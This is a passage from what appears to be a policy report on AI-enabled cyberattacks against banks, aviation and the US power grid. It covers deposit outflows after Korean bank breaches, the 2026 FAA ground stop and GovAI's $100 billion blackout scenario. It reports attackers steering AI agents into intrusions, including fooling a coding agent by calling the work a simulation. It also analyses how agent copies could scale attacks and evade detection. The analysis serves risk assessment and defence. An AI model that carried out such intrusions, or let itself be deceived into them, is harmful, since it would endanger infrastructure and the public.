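Detection failed differently at Binance than at the South Korean banks. Staff caught the June intrusion and responded correctly, but the attackers came back through someone else, much as the intruders at the large Polish heat plant returned months after a warning. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Counting this theft, that is a success rate of about 98%, but a defender with that rate facing as many attacks would still expect about one to succeed each year.

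The theft also matters for South Korea's plans. An internal AI tool helps bank staff because it can act on many machines, and it helped the thieves for the same reason. If banks connect powerful AI tools to internal systems to defend themselves faster, they will have to guard those tools as carefully as they guard the payment system.

### Withdrawals by customers

South Korean depositors also appeared to react. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the five largest banks by about 20 trillion won ($15 billion), or 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, linked the fall to the breaches and added that fixed-term deposits had fallen by more than 2.7 trillion won after rising for five months.

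Almost the same thing happened a year earlier without any hacking. The Korea Herald's *Bank deposits fall, overdraft loans rise amid rush for real estate* (2025) reports that demand deposits at the same five banks fell by 20.19 trillion won between the end of September and 23 October 2025. Bank officials attributed much of that to customers buying shares and property.

The 2025 fall took about 23 days, so the 2026 one was twice as fast. At the 2025 pace, the banks would have lost a little under 10 trillion won in 11 days. The remaining 10 trillion or so, half of the fall, would then be due to the breaches and everything else that differed between the two years. This estimate is crude because deposits may always drop fastest at the start of the month, after companies have paid wages and bills, in which case part of the extra 10 trillion would also be seasonal.

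The stock market, the usual explanation for a fall in deposits, was a weaker one in 2026, however, which makes the breaches a more likely cause. In October 2025 the market was drawing money out of banks, but by the middle of October 2026 investors were moving from shares to bank savings, according to Segye Ilbo's *불안한 주식 대신 예적금”… 3년8개월來 최대폭 증가* (2026). Interest rates could also explain the fall. Banks were paying about 4% on savings and some savings banks about 7%, which gave customers with idle money a good reason to move it, although the five banks' own fixed-term deposits did not grow.

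The total combines all five banks. Separate figures would help show whether customers were reacting to the breaches, because if they were, Shinhan should have lost proportionally more than Woori or NH NongHyup, which kept the attackers out.

There was no general flight from banks. Foreign currency deposits held by South Korean residents rose by $2.32 billion in October to a record $157 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Foreign currency deposits up for 7th month to new record high* (2026). Some of the missing won may have gone into those accounts, but that money would still be in banks, and the deposits had been growing since April.

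A loss of confidence could still harm a bank whose core system is well protected. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so if enough customers withdraw at once, it has to sell assets quickly or borrow from the central bank, even if every balance in its ledger is correct. The South Korean outflow was far too slow to force this. Counting fixed-term deposits, the five banks lost about 1.4% of their deposits in 11 days, and at that rate losing a tenth would have taken about 80 days.

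Agents that can break into many firms at once increase the danger somewhat. After a breach at one bank, a worried customer can move to a competitor and the money stays in the banking system, but the customer has fewer places to go when attackers reach 37 financial companies in five weeks. Stolen records could also make a false claim more convincing. If an attacker published real loan details and said that balances had been altered too, the bank would struggle to disprove it quickly, especially if it had just taken its website offline as a precaution. The Korea Institute of Finance warned even before the October breaches that AI-powered attacks could grow from a problem for single firms into a threat to the whole system, The Korea Herald reported, but so far this is only a possibility.

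Customers' behaviour probably depends more on whether they expect to get their money back than on whether a breach happened. Binance promised to cover the loss itself, reopened withdrawals within days, and reported by 3 November that deposits were again exceeding withdrawals. Shinhan's president told parliament that the bank planned to fully compensate 25,000 customers, but a week later a representative said it was still discussing whether to pay anyone for the leak itself, according to Sports Chosun's *Shinhan Bank chief Jung Sang-hyuk, who championed “internal controls,” faces grilling* (2026). A lawmaker objected that customers who lose money to fraud later will struggle to prove that this leak was the cause. The government hopes to pass a law by the end of the year that would make financial firms compensate victims of phone fraud even when the firms are not at fault.

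## Aviation: the airport ransomware attack of 2025 and the US ground stop of 2026

AI agents have broken into ordinary business computers in the aviation industry, but no publicly known AI-run attack has reached an aircraft or an air traffic control system. The two events that best test the sector's barriers involved no known AI. In September 2025, a ransomware attack on a single supplier disrupted check-in at several European airports. On 13 November 2026, a technician's work on a router in Arkansas led the US government to halt departures across the country.

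### AI agents and aviation businesses

The closest thing to an AI-run attack on aviation is a payment card theft campaign that Gambit Security, the company that recovered the Monterrey attacker's files, disclosed on 22 September 2026. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes how the attacker divided the work among three open-source agents. Strix looked for weak websites, Cairn tried to break into them, and Hermes coordinated the operation and sometimes decided what to do next. The attacker planted card-stealing code on at least 119 websites, and a large US airline was among the organisations affected. Two companies together lost the details of more than 600,000 valid cards, but it is unclear whether the airline was one of them. Examining a target cost an average of $25.46 in AI fees.

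ČT24's *Ruští vyděrači obelhali agenta AI. Ten pro ně napadl několik firem* reports that the Russian-speaking hackers who used the coding assistant Cursor in spring 2026 also broke into the Helideck Certification Agency, a Scottish body that inspects helicopter landing decks. They gave the agent short orders and told it everything was a simulation. That case is at the second of the four levels of AI involvement, and the card thefts are at or near the third. Neither attacker is known to have accessed a system that flights depend on.

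### How hard each system is to reach

Aviation depends on four groups of systems, which differ greatly in how an attacker could get at them.

| Systems | What an attacker has to reach | What staff can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft controls | Onboard networks kept apart from passengers' Wi-Fi | Backup instruments and trained pilots |
| Air traffic control | A private network linking radar sites, radio sites and control centres | Remaining radar and radio, then fewer flights or none |
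| Radio and satellite navigation | Nothing to break into, only a transmitter within range | Ground beacons and directions from controllers |
| Airline and airport IT | Websites, staff accounts and suppliers on the internet | Manual check-in and paper |

Aircraft makers separate the network that flies an airliner from the ones that carry the airline's data and the passengers' entertainment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, must also certify an aircraft's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) that it knew of no successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that pilots use to fly and navigate. It also found that the FAA's certification process follows all the key practices GAO had identified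 for managing cyber risks. In 2020, GAO had found that the FAA had not fully implemented such practices.

That finding concerns the FAA's procedures, and GAO did not test any aircraft. ClearanceJobs' *Government watchdog warned more needs to be done with commercial airplane security* (2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the cybersecurity company Finite State, who warns against drawing too firm a conclusion about aircraft security from the July report because it focuses on governance, including planning documents and budgets. Aircraft exchange more data with the ground than they used to, which gives attackers more places to start. The context-knowledge barrier also works differently for aircraft. Every substation is a little different, but aircraft of one type are nearly identical, so an attacker who learned to interfere with one could reuse much of the work on the rest of the fleet.

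Air traffic control relies on old and specialised equipment. GAO reported in 2024 that the FAA had classified 51 of its 138 air traffic systems as unsustainable, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Few criminals know such equipment, but it is also hard to patch, and a model that has read the manuals may help attackers who don't know it. The FAA divides its computers into four environments, each with its own security perimeter, so an intruder in the agency's office email would still have to cross a boundary to reach another environment. It is less clear how well the FAA guards these perimeters. GAO found in July that the FAA had fully met three of the seven objectives in its plan for protecting its networks, and that only one of the seven offices carrying out its cybersecurity strategy could show that it was monitoring progress.

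Most attacks on aviation probably target business systems. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* summarises the weaknesses that GAO lists behind reported incidents. They include default passwords, unpatched software and poor network segmentation, and are much the same weaknesses that let attackers into power and water companies.

The United States has nearly 20,000 airports, according to CSC 2.0's *Turbulence Ahead* (2025). Attacking them one at a time would run into the operational-capacity barrier, but many airports buy the same software from the same few companies.

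### The attack on check-in software, September 2025

Late on Friday 19 September 2025, ransomware hit MUSE, a system made by the US company Collins Aerospace that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports affected. Staff checked passengers in by hand or on laptops, and queues grew through the weekend. The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed on Monday 22 September that the cause was ransomware.

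Heathrow kept most of its flights, but Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's departures because Collins could not yet supply a secure version of the software. That gives a rough idea of how much traffic the airport thought it could handle without the system. Berlin was still working around the failure several days after the attack.

Recovery was slow partly because the damage was spread over many machines. The BBC, citing an internal Heathrow memo, reported that the attack might have corrupted more than a thousand computers and that staff had to restore most of them in person. According to the memo, Collins rebuilt and restarted its systems, then found that the intruders were still inside. British police arrested a man in his forties within days and released him on bail. Public accounts of the attack do not mention AI.

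One supplier was connected to both Heathrow and Brussels, so the attacker did not have to study each airport or get past its defences separately. The ConnectWise attackers reached hundreds of organisations in much the same way. The airport attack, though, reached only systems whose work staff can do by hand, at a fraction of the speed. Air traffic control and the aircraft kept working, so the attack delayed and cancelled flights but did not endanger any.

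In June 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Olivier Jankovec, who heads the European airports' association, warned that a weakness anywhere in the supply chain could have consequences far beyond one organisation. Passenger Terminal Today's *ACI Europe DG warns of new AI risks to aviation* reports that he asked software and service suppliers to prepare for AI-enabled attacks without delay. AI agents will probably make the most difference soonest in aviation's supply chain, since tools such as ARTEX do best against supplier portals and neglected services.

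### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's control centres, radars and radio sites communicate over a network run by the defence contractor L3Harris. The company has been replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre. On 13 November a technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when data began to flood the network.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, controllers' communications and radar data became unreliable. The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic and spread to several facilities that guide aircraft in and out of airports, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop at 3:54 p.m. L3Harris then disconnected El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced similar equipment about three weeks earlier, and the network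 stabilised. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, and the tracking service FlightAware counted 9,132. Neither count separates out cancellations with other causes. The total passed 18,000 over the following days. The stop lasted less than five hours but caused most of these cancellations, because it left aircraft and crews in the wrong places that evening. The aviation data company Cirium had recorded 827 diversions by then, including 670 aircraft that returned to their departure airports.

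Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radios and radars that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Halting departures reduces the number of aircraft that controllers have to separate while their data may be unreliable. The Contrarian's opinion article *What the Nationwide FAA Shutdown Revealed About U.S. National Security* criticizes the government's handling of the incident but calls the decision to halt departures correct.

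The same rule helps anyone who wants to disrupt flights. An attacker can ground a country's airlines just by making controllers distrust what they see and hear, without endangering any aircraft. Causing a collision would be far harder, because pilots, controllers and onboard collision-warning equipment would all have to fail at once.

Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, though it took them some time to be confident. On 15 November the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed the installation or the router but said he was open to other explanations, and the FBI was assisting (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*). Some people suspected a new AI tool that the FAA had begun using to manage traffic. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused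 flight chaos*).

The FAA and its contractor, L3Harris, still disagree about the cause. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* summarises the preliminary account that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress on 1 December. According to Bedford, the technician first tried to install the router on 21 October but gave up. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through". The router could not configure itself, and the resulting traffic spilled on to a backup copper line and from there across the country. L3Harris says that two types of router in the network were incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse, and that years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility.

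Each account puts more of the blame on the other side, and the difference also matters for security. If Bedford is right, the failure required both a broken line and a technician who continued anyway. If L3Harris is right, the weakness was already in the network, and a competent installation might have triggered the failure.

The FAA had been warned about this kind of failure. A router problem disrupted the network in November 2009 without causing a nationwide ground stop, and Bedford told Congress that he did not think the procedures adopted afterwards had been effective. In January 2023 contract workers deleted critical files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots, which caused the previous nationwide stop. In September 2025 a telecommunications failure delayed and cancelled hundreds of flights in Dallas, and the FAA said that L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked,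 according to AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*. The FAA evidently had not made sure that its network could keep working when one router malfunctioned, although grid operators plan for the loss of much larger components.

### Whether an outsider could have caused it

An outsider would first have had to get into the FAA's network. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network is not connected to the internet, so an attacker would need a person inside an FAA facility. This claim deserves some caution, because Jalopnik is a car website and owners often believe their networks are more isolated than they are. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, came in through a private mobile network. L3Harris's technicians connect to the FAA's network with computers that have presumably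 been connected to something else, and the routers come from commercial makers. An attacker could try to get in through either, but nobody has publicly shown that this would work.

It is harder to judge how much knowledge an attacker would have needed. Duffy said L3Harris had done the same maintenance thousands of times without this result. To plan the same fault in October, an attacker would have had to understand the network better than the company that ran it. But an attacker who had already taken over a router would not need to reproduce the fault, because the flood was only about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Any laptop can generate that many, and the old equipment could not handle them. Getting into the network was therefore a much bigger obstacle than knowing what to do there, whereas the attackers in Ukraine faced the reverse once they had reached the control centres.

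The technician intended no harm and did not know the state of the line he was working on. A careless AI agent inside the network might do similar damage without anyone asking it to, especially if it made as many failed attempts as the OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. This depends on whether the old equipment would react to an agent's clumsy exploration as it did to the routers' messages, and nobody has published a test of that. The agent would also have to get inside the network first, which no AI agent is known to have done.

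Keeping the country's flights grounded would be much harder than stopping them once. Technicians traced the flood to two sites and blocked both the same afternoon or evening. They would have cut off an attacker who controlled only those sites just as quickly. To extend the stop for days, the attacker would need access at many sites and have to keep some of it hidden while L3Harris searched the network. The barrier at that stage is operational capacity. Four hours would still have been enough for an attacker who wanted only a spectacular and expensive disruption.

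The Foundation for Defense of Democracies had raised the possibility of deliberate sabotage seven months earlier. FDD (2026) cited an audit of the FAA's security and argued that an intruder who exploited the gaps it documented could match or exceed the effects of the 2023 outage, which delayed nearly 10,000 flights. The November stop makes disruption on that scale credible, since a fault at one remote site cancelled more flights than the 2023 failure had delayed, but it doesn't show how easily an intruder could get in. In *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*, Edwards (2026) reports that several experts told Newsweek the incident exposed the system's fragility. That fragility under accidents is a reason to expect the same under attack.

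The publicity also revealed the weakness to attackers. The FAA has since removed part of it by disabling the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, and it has stopped installing new ones. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the software. But the old equipment that the flood overwhelmed will take years to replace. The FAA plans to have a new air traffic control system by the end of 2028, and Duffy says the $12.5 billion it has so far does not pay for a new telecommunications network.

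### The other outages of that week

The ground stop came in the same week as other failures, which led people to look for a common cause. A Microsoft outage affected courts, hospitals and the US Congress, and JPMorgan Chase and other banks had trouble. The National Security Agency also had an outage. Microsoft and JPMorgan said that cyberattacks had not caused their problems, and officials have not identified any link between the other incidents and the ground stop, according to Edwards.

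Several large outages in one week are more likely than they seem. If 40 organisations of this prominence each had one newsworthy outage a year, at random times, four or more of the outages would fall in the same week in about one year in three. The real figure would be higher, because many organisations rely on the same suppliers, and a failure at one supplier, such as Microsoft, disrupts many of them at once.

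AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly, by making companies install software updates too quickly. As AI helps people find more software flaws, companies have more updates to install and less time to install them. Google found that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents that continuously compared an application's source code before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, and built a tool to exploit it on systems that had not yet been updated. EuroZprávy.cz's *Google*, a Czech report, adds that attackers may now act before an organisation's next regular maintenance, so administrators are under pressure to install every update immediately. Installing updates without testing them can cause outages.

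In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines around the world cancelled thousands of flights. Small risks add up when updates are frequent. If each update had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, an organisation that installed 200 a year would have about an 18% chance of at least one outage that year, and one that installed 1,000 would have about a 63% chance.

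This argument may not explain any of the events in the week of 13 November. It does not explain the ground stop, because L3Harris was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued, and the FAA has not described the work as a security update. Microsoft's and JPMorgan's denials are not evidence for or against the argument, since a company that broke its own systems with a hurried update could truthfully say that nobody had attacked it. Applying the argument to either company would require evidence that it had just installed a security update, and neither is known to have done so.

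Air traffic control systems change slowly, and engineers test changes before they reach controllers, so a rushed update is less likely to ground flights. But known flaws also stay open longer, so protection depends even more on keeping attackers off the network.

### Faked and jammed signals

An attacker can also interfere with flights without entering any network, because aircraft depend on radio signals that anyone nearby can disturb. Jamming drowns a signal out, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. GAO's second report titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), published that September, found that the FAA had identified these threats to aircraft communications but had not finished assessing the risks or working out what to do about them. The agency also had no defined way to detect all such interference in real time. It had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight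 radio-dependent systems GAO examined, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*.

Pilots, controllers and airlines also exchange text messages, which attackers can intercept or forge. *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links* reports that two of the systems carrying these messages were designed before modern security measures were common and lack ordinary encryption. Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "incredibly insecure". In GAO's example, an attacker sends a pilot a false message cancelling a clearance, which could delay the flight or make it unsafe. A single forgery is less dangerous because a pilot who finds a message odd can check it with the controller by voice. However, voice radio does not verify who is speaking either.

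The fallback procedures have worked in the cases GAO describes. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports that false satellite signals around Dallas in 2022 confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, while pilots navigated by ground beacons and radar guidance. Jamming at Denver the same year made aircraft navigation less accurate and affected onboard safety systems. GAO calls both incidents attacks but does not identify an attacker. Interference can also be accidental, as when a truck driver passing Newark airport in 2012 disrupted its satellite signal.

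AI does little to help with this kind of attack. A model could write a convincing clearance or help someone program a radio, but the attacker still needs a transmitter close enough to the aircraft or the airport. Each transmitter affects one area, so disrupting a whole country would take many of them, and each can be located while it is on. Attackers who can sustain this tend to be governments. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming satellite navigation in their region, which Russia denies.

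Detecting interference is the weak point. Tools exist that would monitor the signals around the clock, but the FAA does not have them, and officials told GAO that the budget was a key reason. The agency can therefore investigate interference only after someone reports it. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

Losing GPS can matter most to small aircraft flying to places with few alternatives. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew had reported losing GPS, as had three other aircraft, and asked controllers for headings. A controller asked the military to stop the jamming, then cleared the ambulance to approach by sight. Investigators have not yet determined why it crashed.

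## How large a grid attack would have to be: the $100 billion scenario

Ukrainian crews restored power within six hours in 2015, and US departures resumed less than five hours after the ground stop of November 2026. A cyberattack that badly damaged a national economy would have to affect far more people for much longer. Matthew van der Merwe works out the size of such an attack in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He analyses an AI-enabled attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage and considers how useful that scenario is for judging the risk of an AI model.

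The figure matches a threshold that OpenAI uses. According to the companion report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, while SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to add costly safeguards, so it matters whether the threshold corresponds to a realistic attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies' thresholds are typically not based on a specific threat model and that governments' thresholds are vague.

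### The size of the gap

Van der Merwe estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $143 per person per day. Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group reached a similar rate for a much smaller attack. They estimated, as Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports, that cutting off 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day, or about $390 a customer. If each customer account serves two people, the same rate for 100 million people over a week gives about $137 billion. A blackout this long and widespread could cost more per person, because backup generators run out of fuel and people cannot simply drive to the next town.

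A 168-hour outage affecting 100 million people would total 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours. The scenario is therefore about 12,400 times larger, which fits GovAI's statement that it is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. Counting people instead of customers in Ukraine would roughly halve that ratio, but many customers there got their power back well before six hours, which raises it again.

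A larger attack may have happened since, on 3 January 2026, when Caracas lost power while US special forces were seizing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Georgia Tech's *Hacking the Grid* attributes the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems rather than bombing, and CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* also mentions a reported US cyberattack. If three million people had lost power for six hours, the total would be 18 million person-hours, and the $100 billion scenario would still be more than 900 times as large.

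The $100 billion scenario involves an outage that affects about 440 times as many people as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid and lasts 28 times as long. An attacker could make up much of the difference in people affected by causing a cascading blackout, in which lines and power plants disconnect to protect themselves and the failure spreads. The attacker would still have to keep the power off for that long.

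### Two ways to keep the power off

Van der Merwe analyses two ways an attacker could cause a blackout of this size, either by physically damaging critical equipment or by triggering a cascading blackout and then sustaining it.

Damage to large generators and transformers would last because they are often built for one location and take months to manufacture. But protective equipment exists to prevent such damage. In a US government test in 2007, engineers wrecked a generator by misusing its connection to the grid, but only after turning its protection off. Real attackers would have to disable that protection without anyone noticing. *Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same $100 billion question, describes the test and adds that Dragos doubts the method would work outside controlled conditions. Sandworm tried to disable protective relays near Kyiv in 2016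 and failed.

A cascade leaves most equipment intact. Tomes estimates that plants that had only disconnected could restart within about a day, and many gas, wind and solar plants much sooner. If owners can restore each site in a day, an attacker who wanted to keep 50 sites down for a week would have to hit every site seven times, six of them after the defenders knew about the first attack. If the attacker had a 50% chance of getting back into a site each day, and one failure meant losing access for good, the site would still be down on the seventh day only 1.6% of the time. Defenders can also block re-entry by taking a site off remote control, as the Ukrainian companies did.

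The owners might prolong the outage themselves. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline encrypted only office computers, but the company kept its fuel pipeline shut for six days because it could not tell how exposed its control systems were. Tomes thinks the most plausible path to $100 billion depends on a similar reaction. In his scenario, operators restore the grid quickly, a second attack blacks it out again, and they refuse to reconnect anything until investigators have checked each plant. Attackers would need to compromise far fewer sites this way, but the scenario, which Tomes calls highly speculative, relies on a guess about how officials would behave while hospitals and waterworks ran out of fuel.

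### Fifty generators or four hundred

The best-known earlier scenario is in *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. Hackers damage generators in the north-east of the United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., lose power. According to Insurance Journal, the scenario includes deaths, disruption to water supplies and transport, and an economic loss of up to $1 trillion. Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's put the likelihood at 1 in 200, a benchmark insurers test themselves against.

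In the Lloyd's scenario, operators need up to three days to restore half the power and 21 days to restore 90%. If power came back steadily between those points, the 93 million people affected would go without it for about 17 billion person-hours in the first three weeks, almost the same as in van der Merwe's scenario. The damage estimates differ mainly because Lloyd's also counted indirect losses over the following five years. The middle version of its three has $130 billion in direct losses and $544 billion in total losses.

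Lloyd's thought that damage to 50 generators, about a tenth of the region's generating capacity, could cause all this. Losing them might trigger a cascade, but Tomes expects about 90% of service to return within a day as the undamaged plants restart. He calculates that attackers would have to damage 50 to 60% of the region's capacity, or about 400 generators, to keep half the region dark for much longer. Otherwise, the outage Lloyd's described would depend on utilities being too afraid of further damage to reconnect.

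Tomes's engineering criticism is convincing, though he wrote his analysis in two weeks and called it tentative. The eightfold disagreement over the number of targets is an example of a wider problem. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that assessments of threats to the grid contradict one another because analysts build their simulations ad hoc and use flawed data. The researchers want shared models and data sets.

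The likelihood estimates are equally uncertain. Tomes put the chance of such an attack at perhaps 0.1 to 1% a year and called this an informed guess. The Lloyd's figure, read as an annual chance, is 0.5%. Neither estimate is based on past events, because no such attack has happened, and both predate the AI agents of 2026.

### Why many targets are the difficulty

Operational capacity appears to be the limiting factor, because the attacker has to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Van der Merwe found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route.

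A grid attack requires a wider range of capabilities than a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Halstead and Righetti argue that a destructive worm has one main bottleneck, a powerful exploit (code that uses a software flaw) that works on widely used software without any action by the victim. After someone leaked such exploits from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, attackers used them in the WannaCry worm in May and the NotPetya worm in June. No comparable leak would let someone black out a third of the United States. The attacker would also need people or agents able to hide in control networks, understand protective equipment, write software for several makers' devices and counter the repair crews.

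An attack on more targets requires a higher success rate. Suppose an attacker targets 50 sites, with the same independent chance of success at each.

| Chance of success at each site | All 50 fall | At least 25 of the 50 fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Practically never | 0.2% |
| 50% | Practically never | 56% |
| 60% | Practically never | 94% |
| 90% | 0.5% | Practically always |
| 95% | 8% | Practically always |
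| 99% | 61% | Practically always |

An attacker who needs all 50 sites must succeed at each about 98.6% of the time to have an even chance overall. If any 25 will do, a rate slightly below 50% is enough. The Lloyd's scenario requires a lower rate still. Robert Knake noted in a 2017 memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that only 10% of the targeted generators had to go down. Fifty successes would then require about 500 attempts. A small gain in skill could turn a likely failure into a likely success, because the chance of reaching 50 would be 6% at an 8% success rate, about 50% at 10% and about 93% at 12%.

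Tomes's version of the scenario requires damaging 400 generators. By his count, the eastern grid had 676 generators of more than 100 megawatts in 2015, so the attack would have to damage about 59% of them.

Real sites are not independent, and that can help the attacker. Utilities buy the same controllers and hire the same contractors, so one weakness may exist in many places, as it did at the 30 Polish wind and solar farms. A single flaw with a 20% chance of opening all 50 sites would give the attacker far better odds than separate attacks with a 90% chance of success at each site, which would have only a 0.5% chance of opening all 50. Tomes expects an attack on 50 generators to take much less than 50 times the effort of an attack on one. But an attacker who depends on one flaw can lose every site to one software update. A flaw shared by many small sites also may not give access to the systems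 behind them, as Polish grid companies' use of simple serial links shows.

The US grid has about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, according to Knake's memo. This variety protects the country as a whole, though not any particular town. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (March 2026), McDonnell wrote that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but a senior energy official told him that expanding the grid to power AI was giving attackers more targets.

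### What copies of an AI agent could do

In 2015 the attackers in Ukraine took more than six months to attack three companies. At that pace one team would need over eight years to attack 50, and 17 teams would have to work at the same time to finish as quickly. Few organisations can assemble that many teams, but anyone with enough money can run 17 copies of an agent.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), skilled labour was the main constraint on the number of attacks, and advanced AI is removing that constraint. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes future systems that could conduct entire cyberattacks at machine speed. Fortune (2026) reports that, in a laboratory test, AI-driven malware from University of Toronto researchers took over nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week without human help.

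Computing costs would not stop a well-funded group. AISI put the cost of one full attempt on its simulated company network at about $85 with a leading model. A hundred attempts at each of 50 sites would cost about $425,000. Halstead and Righetti grade attackers by people, time and budget. They allow up to $1 million for an operation by a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals. A state such as North Korea or Iran might use 100 people for a year and $10 million, and the most capable states 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion. AI agents could let the smaller groups afford as much labour as the larger ones.

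The advantage of making many cheap attempts is clearest when any victim will do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) concerns attackers who want money and can profit this way even at low success rates. A grid attacker, however, needs to cut enough power in one region at one time, so breaking into 50 small utilities in 50 states would not cause a cascading blackout.

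Some of the preparation also has to be repeated for each site. An agent that has learned to read one maker's manuals can read them for every site, but somebody still has to steal each site's drawings and settings. The Internet Security Alliance's *ISA National Defense Cyber Threat Report* describes how Volt Typhoon stayed in a Massachusetts power utility for more than 300 days in 2023, collecting data on its OT. A model can analyse such data quickly, but running more copies of it does not provide missing settings or a spare relay for testing.

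Access also lapses over time. An attacker that lost access to a fifth of its sites by the chosen day would need to have prepared about 63 to have 50 working. Agents could repair lost access, but each check gives defenders another chance to detect them.

An attacker's chance of staying hidden depends as much on how long the preparation takes as on how many sites it involves. Suppose each site has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of finding the intruder and raising an alarm that reaches all the others. An attacker who holds 50 sites for 300 days has a 22% chance of going unnoticed. With 100 sites, the chance is 5%. If AI agents cut the preparation to 30 days, those figures rise to 86% and 74%.

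Suppose an attacker needs 25 sites and has a 30% chance of success at each. Preparing 50 sites would almost certainly fail, while preparing 100 would give an 89% chance of getting at least 25 if nobody notices. Allowing for discovery, that chance falls to about 66% if preparation takes 30 days and about 4% if it takes 300. With these invented figures, preparing faster would help the attacker more than any likely improvement in skill.

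The gain depends on the agents being as hard to detect as the people they replace. If they worked ten times faster but were ten times as likely to be noticed on any given day, the attacker would be back at 4%. Irregular's tests suggest that avoiding detection would be difficult, since GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at attacking networks but barely at evading detection. However, defenders can misread the signs of an attack, as staff at the smaller Polish heat plant did.

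AI agents therefore probably ease the operational-capacity constraint without removing it. They replace much of the labour, but to cause a week-long blackout they would have to keep defeating engineers' efforts to restore the grid. No test or known attack has shown whether they can.

### Who would attack

According to van der Merwe, the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack. Halstead and Righetti count about five states in the top class, including the United States, China and Russia. The risk of retaliation or escalation appears to deter these states outside active conflict, so it is unclear how much their behaviour would change with better AI. The reported attack on Caracas fits this view, since it came during a military operation.

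Former US officials and security executives interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) also raised the fear of retaliation and the danger of accidental escalation. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because using the best tools on everything would waste them.

Less capable groups have fewer reasons for restraint. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that terrorists and individuals, as well as states, could use AI to launch a large attack. The Center for AI Safety compares AI that can carry out an entire attack on infrastructure to a new "superweapon" that could be easier to acquire than nuclear weapons.

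The number of capable attackers matters because deterrence has to work on every one of them. If five states each had a one-in-1,000 chance of launching such an attack in a given year, an attack would happen about once every 200 years. If AI gave the same ability to 10,000 individuals, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to use it in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 63%.

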